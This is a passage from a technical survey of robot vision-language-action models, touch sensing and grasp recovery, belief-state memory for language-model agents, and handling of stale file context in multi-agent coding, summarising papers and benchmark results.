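Black and colleagues also ran 480 trials on a two-armed robot, covering six tasks such as lighting a candle with a match. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking made progress as quickly as before, while the method with pauses slowed down. Two methods that average chunks shook the robot enough to trigger its safety stop. Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less often.

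### What cameras and joint angles leave out

In the bottle task, the bottle weighs 38 grams when empty and 422 grams when full, but it looks the same. In the notation for partial observability,

*O*(image | full) = *O*(image | empty).

*Learning to Feel the Future* (2025) lists contact, friction and the first signs of slipping among the facts that a robot can't determine from ordinary camera images. A robot's hand also hides part of whatever it holds. A plug resting on the rim of its socket can look much like one that has started to go in.

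Van der Merwe and colleagues added touch sensors to the gripper. Each fingertip has a soft gel pad printed with markers, and a small camera behind the pad records how the markers shift when something pulls on it. Their software resets the starting image just after each grasp, so that later shifts mainly show the object's weight or a collision rather than the squeeze of the fingers. It then draws the shifts as coloured lines at the fingertips in the ordinary camera images, so the model needs no new type of input.

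They compared this with π0.5 without touch, π0.5 with the raw gel images as extra camera views, and π0.5 with a separate network for touch. Each version trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task and attempted each of four tasks 30 times:

| Task | With touch drawn on the images | The three other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the bottle by weight | 24 of 30 | At or below chance (one in two) |
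| Balance an object with a shifting centre of mass | 25 of 30 | At or below chance (one in three) |
| Fit a gear and insert a plug | 45 of 60 | Lower on both tasks |
| All four tasks | 94 of 120 | Under half |

The version without touch data couldn't tell a full bottle from an empty one, even though it had the joint angles. Two other versions had the same touch data as the successful one but did no better than chance on weight and balance. So the form of the data mattered as much as having it, just as it matters how a dialog box is presented to a screen agent. The tasks were chosen to depend on touch, so the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary picking and placing. The lines also discard detail, such as the exact shape of the contact.

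*FORTH* (2026) describes other systems that use touch. Some turn touch into tokens alongside the text, some add a touch-based adjustment to an existing visual model, and others predict contact before it happens. In *UniTacVLA* (2026), a fast controller uses current and predicted touch readings to correct the slower action chunks between model calls, so the robot can react to a slip without waiting for the next chunk.

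### Does a robot notice a failed grasp?

A VLA may fail to grasp an object and still move its empty gripper to the destination. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao et al., 2026) suggests that the model relies too much on the position of its arm. In recordings of successful tasks, a raised arm moving towards the destination is nearly always holding an object, so the joint angles alone are enough to predict that the arm should keep going. The recordings also contain few examples of retrying.

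Their system, FoRe, has separately trained policies (programs that choose movements) for grasping, carrying and retrying. To train the retry policy, the researchers put the robot in a position it would reach after a missed grasp and leave the object on the table. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the force reading stays up when the arm lifts, and 0 if it doesn't. During a task, a simple controller switches between the policies by combining the force reading with the command to the gripper:

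| Gripper command | Force | What it indicates | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Above a set threshold | Contact with an object | Carry it |
| Hold | At or below the threshold while carrying | A missed or dropped object | Retry |
| Release | At or below the threshold | A deliberate release | Start the next grasp |

FoRe raised π0.5's success rate on a real robot with a suction gripper from 48.3 to 70.0 per cent, and that of VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, from 26.7 to 51.7 per cent. In simulation, Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones helped VLA-Adapter:

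| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 69.2% |
| Separate grasping and carrying, no retries | 76.2% |
| Retries with the ordinary grasping policy | 82.4% |
| Full FoRe | 87.6% |
| Full FoRe, but switching only by gripper command | 74.3% |
| Full FoRe, but switching only by force | 80.1% |

The ability to retry accounts for 11.4 of the 18.4 points gained. Force alone did not reliably show whether the robot had lost an object, because it decreases both when the robot loses one and when it puts one down.

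A robot can also detect a missed grasp without a force sensor. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, FoRe raised VLA-Adapter from 91.0 to 98.6 per cent, but CycleVLA, which uses a vision-language model to guide retries, reached 97.6 per cent. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) detects failures from the gripper's own signals and the movement of the arm. For example, a two-fingered gripper that closes completely probably has nothing in it. FoRe may also miss a failure if the gripper never touches the object, because the controller might not reach the stage at which it checks for one.

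*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often models recovered from a failed step without help. π0.5 recovered in 30.8 per cent of cases, Wall-X in 20.5 per cent, ACT in 6.5 per cent and SmolVLA in 3.2 per cent. ACT's figure is 2 recoveries out of 31, so small differences mean little, but all four models usually failed to recover. These rates do not separate failures to notice a mistake from failures to correct it. Black and colleagues found that π0.5 generally retried well in their tasks, so recovery may depend heavily on the task and the training data.

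### Two models, one robot

Some robots use a slower reasoning model to plan a task and a VLA to carry out each step. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, calls the VLA as a tool. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model looks up the weather forecast and sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA turns the instruction into movements.

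The reasoning model then judges from camera images when the step is finished, instead of relying on a report from the VLA. This gives the system a separate check, unlike a coding agent that receives only a subagent's final answer. But if both models work from the cameras, neither can see whether a plug is fully in its socket. Sometimes the reasoning model needs several camera views, as it did to tell whether the robot had moved a packet of biscuits from a basket to a place beside a bowl.

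A judgement can also arrive too late. The researchers tested success detection five times per second on recorded robot runs, comparing each frame with the latest answer available at that moment. Models often took so long that their answers were out of date. For example, a model could report that the gripper was holding a bottle that had already slipped.

On eight long tasks, the researchers compared two reasoning models paired with the same VLA and classified the failures on individual steps:

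| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA unable to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the improvement. Misjudging the end of a step was the least common cause in both systems.

The VLA can also correct itself. It writes short notes on its next movement before acting. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near the left, the VLA's next note was to pick it up with the left hand. On the eight long tasks, however, the VLA alone earned at most 44 per cent of the available progress score, while the two models together often reached nearly 80 per cent.

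### The systems of 2026

Google introduced the next generation in July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as extending control "from feet to fingertips". Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, still calls a VLA as a tool. According to Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2, son IA qui fait collaborer plusieurs robots*, ER 2 processes continuous video, while earlier versions used still images, and the robot keeps moving while the model plans the next step.

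Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model finds key moments in an action with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size matters little when a robot puts a box on a shelf, but it could make a robot overfill a glass of water. Judging how far a task has progressed is harder, and the model chose the correct band out of five, from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent complete, 57.4 per cent of the time, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

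The VLA's success rates vary widely. Innovation Post reports that Apollo, a humanoid robot, succeeded in 92 per cent of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of its attempts to screw one in. To screw a bulb in, the robot must line up a thread that its hand and the socket partly hide, which may explain some of the difference. The model completed 89.6 per cent of precise insertions with a two-armed Franka robot, so it can do some fine contact work.

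In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor that Google describes as its most capable VLA. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports Google's figures from 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and measuring out liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent over earlier versions, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. In a pilot project at Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 robots sorted car parts into trays with a success rate of 96 per cent. The parts and trays in such work are known in advance, so this figure is little evidence of how the same robots would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

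## How does an agent keep track of what it cannot currently see?

An agent that closes a drawer or scrolls past a table may still need to know what was there. Hidden facts like these caused many of the failures in OSWorld 2.0, and false premises were the most common cause in the terminal tests. Decision theory's exact method for handling such facts is to keep a probability for every possible state of the environment and update those probabilities after each step. Language-model agents usually work from a transcript or a written summary instead, and researchers have tried several ways to bring these closer to the exact method.

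### Updating a belief state

A belief state, *b*, is a list of probabilities. The number *b*(*s*) is the probability that the environment is in state *s*, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about what a model thinks.

The update uses the transition probabilities *T* and observation probabilities *O* from the standard decision model. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the usual rule. After action *a* and observation *o*, the agent should:

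1. Predict where the action may have led: *b̄*(*s′*) = Σₛ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*).
2. Weight each state by how likely it makes the new observation: *w*(*s′*) = *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × *b̄*(*s′*).
3. Normalise, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again: *b′*(*s′*) = *w*(*s′*) / (sum of all the weights).

In the renaming example, step 2 multiplies the probability of each possible state by 1 after the empty reply from `mv`, so the probabilities don't change.

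### Two doors and a tiger

In a standard exercise, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening correctly indicates which door the tiger is behind 85 per cent of the time. At the start, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.50.

| Sound | Weight for "tiger left" | Weight for "tiger right" | New probability of "tiger left" |
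|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.425 / 0.500 = 0.85 |
| Left | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.97 |
| Right | 0.97 × 0.15 = 0.1455 | 0.03 × 0.85 = 0.0255 | 0.1455 / 0.171 = 0.85 |

The agent's best action can depend on these probabilities. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. If *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door gains 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) points on average. That is a loss of 6.5 points at *p* = 0.85 and a gain of 6.7 points at *p* = 0.97, so the second sound makes the door worth opening.

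The three sounds together produce the same belief as a single sound on the left. An agent that has stored 0.85 can therefore throw away its record of the sounds without losing anything it needs for the decision. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic.

The prediction step has no effect here because the tiger stays where it is. If the tiger had a 10 per cent chance of changing rooms before each new sound, the probability of 0.85 would first fall to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and a second sound on the left would raise it only to 0.95. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left this step out by mistake, which gives wrong probabilities whenever the state can change.

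### How text worlds test memory

In a text game, a program stores the complete state of a small world and describes only the part around the player. TextWorld generates such games, with rooms, keys, containers and recipes. ALFWorld provides text games about household chores, based on the ALFRED household simulation. Because the program records where everything is, researchers can check what an agent has remembered as well as whether it finished the task.

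Suppose an agent has to bring some keys and a mug to a desk. In the kitchen, it puts the keys in a drawer, closes it and sees that the countertop is empty. It then walks to the study. The description of the study doesn't mention the keys, and no later description will until the agent reopens the drawer. If nobody else can move objects, the prediction step keeps the keys in the drawer with probability 1. The agent hasn't found the mug, which can only be in the cabinet or the sink. A correct belief state would therefore give probability 0.5 to "keys in the drawer, mug in the cabinet" and 0.5 to "keys in the drawer, mug in the sink".

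A language model that receives the full transcript has all the evidence for these probabilities, but it must recompute them from the text at every call. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two transcripts can justify the same belief and still lead the model to different actions. In the tiger problem, "left, left, right" and "left" should lead to the same action, but they are different inputs to a language model. A transcript also grows with every step until the harness has to shorten it.

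### Rewriting one summary

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested agents whose only memory was a short written summary. The harness calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model writes a new summary from the old one, the last action and its result. In the second, it chooses an action from the task instructions and the new summary, without the transcript.

One example comes from Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. The word was GUARD, and DeepSeek R1's summary listed R as in the word and C, O, N and Y as excluded. The model guessed STARE, and the game's feedback showed that A and R were in the right positions and that S, T and E were not in the word. The new summary included all of this.

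Models sometimes made mistakes when they updated their records of what had happened. Lidayan and colleagues ran 40 rounds each of Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game and a customer-service simulation. When models relied on these records instead of the full transcript, success fell by up to 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 50 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models reasoned badly about a new result, for example by assuming that a code could not contain the same digit twice, or recorded an earlier result that had never occurred. Without the transcript, they could not go back and check the evidence. They corrected some errors when later results contradicted them, but only after wasting guesses.

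It is hard to decide how much evidence a summary should keep. In one round of Twenty Questions, the answer was a waistcoat. After 15 steps, DeepSeek R1's summary had narrowed the answer to strapless bridal wear, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's listed all 15 replies and settled on a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. Misleading replies from GPT-4o-mini, the model answering the questions, may partly explain both mistakes. A reader could still question individual replies in Gemini's list, but R1's summary kept mainly the conclusions. Gemini's summaries in this game were longer than the transcript they replaced.

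Training can make summaries more accurate. In Combination Lock, a three-character version of Wordle, a program can calculate exactly which characters remain possible at each position. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model when its summary matched this calculation. After training, it made 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 for a model rewarded only for winning and 9.7 for a trained model with the full transcript. In a programming task with no exact answer to check summaries against, they rewarded summaries that let the model reconstruct the latest observation. Its code then passed 47.9 per cent of its tests, up from 45.5 per cent, but a model with the full transcript reached 51.9 per cent.

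### Recording progress

A summary that the model rewrites at every step can lose a fact at any of them. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, avoid rewriting by keeping a structured record with five parts:

- the user's request;
- the current stage of the task, such as "find the mug";
- the actions the agent has already tried at this stage;
- the actions now available;
- earlier observations that the model chose to save.

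At each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, updates the stage and chooses an action, all in one call. In the kitchen example, the record would include the keys only if the model had saved the observation about the drawer.

Jiang and colleagues trained models on successful runs in which another language model had labelled the useful actions, the stages and the observations worth saving. On eight kinds of task in the AgentGym collection, an 8-billion-parameter model using their method, PABU, completed 81.0 per cent, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best earlier method. It took an average of 9.5 steps, while an earlier method whose step count was recorded took 13.0.

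Most of this improvement may come from the training rather than the form of memory. Using a 1-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Actions that the model learned to imitate | Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All actions in successful runs | Full transcript | 48.5% |
| Only the useful actions | Full transcript | 80.5% |
| Useful actions, also substituted for unhelpful ones | Full transcript | 84.5% |
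| The same | PABU | 90.0% |

Better training examples account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and the new memory for the remaining 5.5. The new memory also halved the text the model had to read. But the model must judge an observation's value when it arrives. If the model doesn't save a clue because it seems irrelevant at the time, the agent can't recover it later. Jiang and colleagues state that the record is not a set of probabilities, so it has no fixed place for the fact that the mug is equally likely to be in the cabinet or the sink.

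### Writing down uncertainty

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, add this missing uncertainty in words. One model writes a list of separate claims, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model receives the goal, the claims and the latest observation, and chooses the action. "Confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact at this step, and "almost certain" means that it observed the fact earlier and has seen nothing against it since. In the study, the list might be:

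```
It is confirmed that I am in the study.
It is almost certain that the keys are in the kitchen drawer.
It is possible that the mug is in the cabinet.
It is possible that the mug is in the sink.
```

Singh and colleagues trained both models together on one kind of TextWorld game, in which the agent explores rooms and collects an object. They tested the models on harder games of the same kind, on treasure hunts and on cooking tasks. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

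| Version | Average of the three games | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 79.3% | 69.0% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 65.3% | 48.0% |
| Claims and labels, but only the action model trained | 56.7% | 35.5% |
| Plain summary, but only the action model trained | 45.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript, trained to choose actions directly | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| PABU | 62.7% | 32.5% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows is the best way to judge the labelled claims, because the researchers left the memory-writing model fixed in both. Labelled claims scored 11.4 points higher on average than a plain summary, though not on cooking tasks. The whole method beat the agent with the full transcript by 5.3 points, again except on cooking.

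Separate claims still don't record how facts depend on each other. The list in the example leaves out that the mug must be in exactly one of the two places. If a program reads "possible" as 0.5 and treats the claims as independent, it gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the mug being in both places and the same probability to its being in neither. The model that chooses the actions may well infer that a mug can't be in two places at once, but many dependencies are less obvious, such as which of two keys opens which of two doors.

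### Keeping alternatives apart

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores whole alternatives side by side, as lists of numbers rather than text. One list, the common state, holds what all the alternatives share, such as the position of the keys. Eight more lists represent different hypotheses about the rest, and each has a weight. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, and the mug is in the cabinet in one and in the sink in the other. The probability that it is in both places at once is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, while the probability of each place is 0.5, as in the correct belief state.

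After an action, the software compares how well each hypothesis predicted the result:

evidence for a hypothesis = log(probability it gave the result) − average of these logs.

Suppose the agent opens the cabinet and finds no mug. If this result had a probability of 0.1 under the cabinet hypothesis and 0.8 under the sink hypothesis, and there are no other hypotheses, their evidence scores are −1.04 and +1.04. These scores take the place of the weighting step in the exact rule. A trained network then revises them, and another trained function sets the new weights, so the result only approximates the exact calculation. The language model receives the memory as 12 extra tokens at every step, however long the task has lasted.

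In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a bowl under a lamp. It saw the lamp on a dresser early on, then spent several steps searching drawers. When it found a bowl on a desk, the agent picked up the bowl, went straight back to the dresser and turned on the lamp.

Ding and colleagues compared LAMB with other forms of memory on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (science experiments in a text simulation) and Crafter (a survival game). The first two columns show tasks completed, and the last shows the average share of Crafter's 22 achievements.

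| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| PABU | 86.5% | 61.5% | 32.3% |
| Agent-BRACE | 30.5% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the tasks, full transcript | 62.5% | 40.5% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no training on the tasks, full transcript | 97.5% | 72.5% | 50.9% |

LAMB uses the same Qwen3-8B model as the agent in the fourth row, so its memory and training helped a lot. But a stronger model with an ordinary transcript did better on ALFWorld and came fairly close on Crafter. How the methods rank also depends on who tests them. Agent-BRACE scored 17 points higher than PABU in the TextWorld games but 56 points lower here. The games, models and training all differed, so neither result settles which form of memory is better.

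Agents with poor memories tend to repeat themselves. Ding and colleagues judged 34.1 per cent of PABU's actions on ALFWorld redundant, compared with 16.4 per cent of LAMB's. About 20 per cent of PABU's actions retried something that had already failed, without any change that could make it work. On ScienceWorld, however, PABU took fewer redundant actions than LAMB but completed fewer tasks.

The separate hypotheses contribute less than the overall scores suggest. With a limit of 50 actions on ALFWorld, LAMB completed 95.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version with only the common state. LAMB also loses the main advantage of text, which is that a person can read the memory to find a mistake. Ding and colleagues show that the eight lists affect the language model differently, but this doesn't prove that each represents a distinct possibility. Training also requires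 the true state of the environment, which a simulator can supply but an ordinary computer or kitchen can't.

### Calculating the probabilities exactly

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, a conventional program outside the language model, applies the three-step rule after every observation and gives the model only the resulting probabilities. In the tiger problem, the model might receive "left 0.97, right 0.03" and choose a door. The engine withholds the transcript so that two records with the same meaning can't lead to different choices.

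They tested the engine on the tiger problem and on a simulated cyberattack. They compared it with alternatives including agents that reasoned from the transcript, an agent that described its uncertainty in words and two conventional planning programs. They report that the engine improved the agent's rewards, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its choices. They also prove that the probabilities contain all the information the best possible strategy needs. The proof doesn't guarantee that a language model will find that strategy, since the model could receive the correct probabilities and still open the wrong door.

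The engine needs someone to supply the possible states and the exact values of *T* and *O*. Wrong values give precise but misleading answers. If listening is 60 per cent reliable but the engine is set to 85 per cent, two sounds on the left produce a belief of 0.97, when the correct figure is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69. The number of states also grows very quickly. Ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places have 20¹⁰ arrangements, or about ten trillion. Nobody could list the states of a real desktop, let alone the probability that each one leads to another. The method suits small, well-understood problems, while written summaries can describe situations that nobody has listed in advance.

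### When is a summary enough to predict from?

A summary doesn't have to contain everything, so researchers need a way to tell whether it contains enough. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, propose a test based on prediction. Write *h* for the history, *z* for the summary and *a* for the next action. The summary is sufficient if

*p*(next observation | *h*, *a*) = *p*(next observation | *z*, *a*)

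for every possible history and action. In other words, someone who has the summary can predict the result of any next action as well as someone who has the whole transcript.

This definition requires the summary to support predictions only one step ahead. When the agent is in the study, no single action will show it the inside of the kitchen drawer, so a summary that leaves out the keys could pass, even though the agent will need to know where they are after it walks to the kitchen. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition, under which the summary must support predictions over a whole sequence of future actions. A summary that leaves out the keys would then fail on a sequence such as "go to the kitchen, open the drawer".

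Wang and colleagues also make their model less likely to lose facts when it predicts several steps ahead. The model writes only what each action changes, such as "the drawer is now open", and a program applies the change and copies everything else. At ten steps ahead, this method did 12.3 per cent better on ScienceWorld than the best alternative that worked directly from the transcript.

If a model can predict from anything besides its summary, accurate predictions don't show that the summary is good. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this by considering a model that writes a summary and then predicts the next observation from both the summary and the transcript. It could write "nothing to report" every time and still predict perfectly from the transcript. This is impossible if the model has only the summary, because whenever two histories require different predictions but have the same summary,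 the model must get at least one wrong.

They trained a model under this restriction on recorded runs of TextWorld and ScienceWorld. It predicted the next observation about as well as models that could also use the transcript, and its summaries matched the simulator's facts up to 57 per cent better. Its advantage grew with the number of steps it had to predict without new observations, from 5 per cent for one step to 80 per cent for nine.

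### Why good scores don't prove accurate beliefs

ABBEL removes the transcript before the model acts, so its agents can't bypass the summary in this way. But completing a task is a much weaker test than predicting every observation. An agent that opens a door at random avoids the tiger half the time. An agent that is 95% sure where the tiger is will open the same door and earn the same reward as one that is 99.9% sure, although at most one of those probabilities can be right.

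ALFWorld also seems to require less memory than its design suggests. Ding and colleagues trained a version of their agent without memory. It received only the goal, the latest observation, the last action and the available actions, yet it completed 82 per cent of the tasks within 50 actions. PABU's results also suggest that the tasks require little memory. Another model was given only the record that PABU kept eight steps after an observation, and had to pick out that observation from four candidates. It was right a third of the time, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, yet PABU completed 86.5 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks. PABU is designed to discard observations, so some of those tested may never have mattered to the task.

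Agent-BRACE shows that rewarding accuracy can reduce success on some tasks. When Singh and colleagues removed the two training rewards for accurate claims, the average score fell from 79.3 to 75.3 per cent, but the cooking score rose from 69 to 82.

They also measured the accuracy of the claims directly, using the Brier score. They converted each label into a probability *p*, set *y* to 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and averaged (*p* − *y*)² over all claims. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game, which is still worse than the chance level of 0.25, although Singh and colleagues describe it as better.

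Part of the problem is the scoring method, which counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, as if the claim were certainly false. In the early steps, 68 per cent of the "unknown" claims were true, and each of those received the worst possible score. The "confirmed" label was much more reliable, with at least 95 per cent of those claims true. The agent could therefore generally rely on the claims it marked as certain, even though its overall score was poor, and a task score alone would not have revealed either fact.

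## What happens when files or notes change after an agent has read them?

When an agent reads a file, the harness copies the text into the prompt. If a colleague or another agent then edits the file, the model still has the earlier version in its context window on every later call. Screenshots and copies of database records, web pages and project notes can go out of date in the same way.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition. If the agent obtained the text *o* by reading a source *R*, then *o* is stale at step *j* if it is still in the prompt and

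*o* ≠ read(*R*, *j*),

where read(*R*, *j*) is what the agent would get by reading the source again at that step.

Text can also be out of date when an agent first reads it. Some agents search a project through an index, a catalogue of its contents that a program prepares in advance. If the program hasn't updated the index since the last edit, a search can return lines that are no longer in any file. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises developers to accept only evidence that matches the current state of the project.

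### A renamed function

Suppose an online shop's `get_price` function is in `prices.py`, and an agent has to add a total to the checkout page in `checkout.py`.

| Step | What happens | Name in `prices.py` on the disk | Name in the agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads both files | `get_price` | `get_price` |
| 2 | A colleague renames the function and updates the existing calls, none of which is in `checkout.py` | `find_price` | `get_price` |
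| 3 | The agent adds a call to `get_price` in `checkout.py` | `find_price` | `get_price` |

If the agent runs the new code, Python reports that it can't find `get_price`. The error is easy to notice, and the agent can probably fix it within a few steps. It would be worse if the colleague had kept the name but changed the function to return cents instead of euros. The code would then run without an error and charge €1,200 for an item that costs €12.

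### Checks before an edit

Some editing tools reject an edit if the agent hasn't read the current version of the file. Roman and Roman (2026) describe two such checks in *Orchestral AI*, a paper on their software for building agents. The editing tool rejects edits to any file the agent hasn't read in the current conversation, with a message to read it first. It also tracks a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents. If the hash has changed since the agent read the file, the tool rejects the edit and returns the times of the last reading and the last change, with a message to read the file again. Bui's OpenDev has a similar check and also allows only one write to a file at a time.

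These checks stop an agent from overwriting a colleague's changes to the same file. They don't catch the renamed function, because the agent is editing `checkout.py`, which it has read and nobody else has changed. They have other gaps too:

- A shell command such as `sed` changes the file without going through the editing tool.
- The tool may count a file as read when the agent has seen only part of it, or when the harness has since cleared the text from the prompt.
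- An agent that answers a question without editing anything never triggers the check.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, designed a system, STORM, that would catch the rename. Several agents share one folder, and each file has a version number that rises by one with every edit. STORM accepts an edit only if

version the agent read = current version

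for every file the agent has read, including files it isn't editing. If the rename takes `prices.py` from version 4 to version 5, STORM rejects the edit to `checkout.py` and lists `prices.py` as out of date.

Many systems instead give each agent its own copy of the project and merge the copies at the end. In the example, Git would merge the two sets of changes without reporting a conflict because they affect different files, but the combined program would fail. STORM's developers compared the two approaches on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write missing code for 16 Python projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5 per cent of each project's tests, compared with 63.8 per cent for agents with separate copies and 66.4 per cent for a single agent. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM also beat separate copies, but a single agent had a higher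 average than either. STORM's agents also see each other's work immediately and leave comments explaining their code, so these results don't show how much the version check contributes.

A check this broad can also reject an edit because someone corrected a spelling mistake in a file the agent once opened. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that repeating work after every conflict wastes minutes of a model's reasoning, and that locking files makes other agents wait just as long. Its software tells an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then judges whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the steps that depended on the old text.

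### Habits in place of checks

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a file changes after an agent reads it but before the agent writes to it. They first replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, so that only the harness could prevent data loss.

| How the script wrote to the file | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
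| The harness's own file tool | Rejected the write | Overwrote the other edit | Overwrote the other edit |
| A shell command | Overwrote the other edit | Overwrote the other edit | Overwrote the other edit |

Five of the six routes had no check. But when a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran in the same three harnesses, the other edit survived in all 99 valid runs. The model either reread the file before writing or added its text to the end instead of replacing existing text. The researchers excluded another 12 runs because the write never finished.

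This is a good record, but it doesn't rule out occasional losses. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in 99 independent runs would still be

0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

At that rate, agents would destroy about 30 edits in every 1,000 collisions. The result also comes from one model on short tasks, and the habit might be weaker in a different model or with a long, crowded prompt, without anyone noticing.

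Even if a model always rereads a file before writing to it, another edit can arrive in the seconds between the two steps. A program can close this gap by comparing versions and writing the file in one uninterrupted operation. Rereading is still useful where no such program exists, but it does not guarantee that the model won't overwrite someone else's edit.

Even when a file keeps two agents' edits, the edits may not work together. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes merging software that never loses text when two agents type at once. If the agents insert incompatible definitions of the same function, both definitions remain in the file and the program no longer compiles.

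### CONCORD: correcting the prompt

An agent can also give a wrong answer based on outdated text without writing to any file. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When the user asks about an order of 60, the agent replies that the order doesn't qualify.

Their system, CONCORD, corrects the prompt itself:

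1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters the prompt, CONCORD records which file and lines it came from, its place in the prompt and the file's version. The version is a hash of the contents.
2. **Detection.** When an edit changes the hash, CONCORD finds every passage that came from that file, including passages in other agents' prompts. It then checks whether the edit affected the lines in question.
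3. **Repair.** If the change is small, CONCORD replaces the old passage with the new text. If it is larger, CONCORD leaves the passage out of later prompts and makes the agent read the file again.

A change counts as small if the passage keeps the same number of tokens and no more than two of them, or a fifth if that is more, differ. It also counts as small if a similarity score is at least 0.78. Changing a threshold from 100 to 50 would normally qualify, so the next prompt would contain the new value.

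CONCORD's developers tested it on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They put a false fact in the documents, let the agent read it, and immediately restored the original. The agent could search and read files but had no shell. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored documents.

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
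|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| A tool that shows the change, which the agent must use before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| CONCORD | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The agents also answered all 40 questions correctly when the documents never changed. CONCORD used 46 per cent fewer tokens than the tool in the third row.

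The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. GLM-5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the other 22. Without any help, agents often repeated the false fact. Rereading protected files in the 99 runs, but these results suggest that agents can't be relied on to reread when they only have to answer a question, although the two experiments used different models and tools.

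CONCORD's perfect score comes from a small test designed around the fault it repairs. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a colleague's change in an ordinary text editor. It also doesn't update the agent's own plans and summaries, so if the agent has already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in its notes, that sentence stays in the prompt beside the corrected file.

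### Instruction files that no longer match the code

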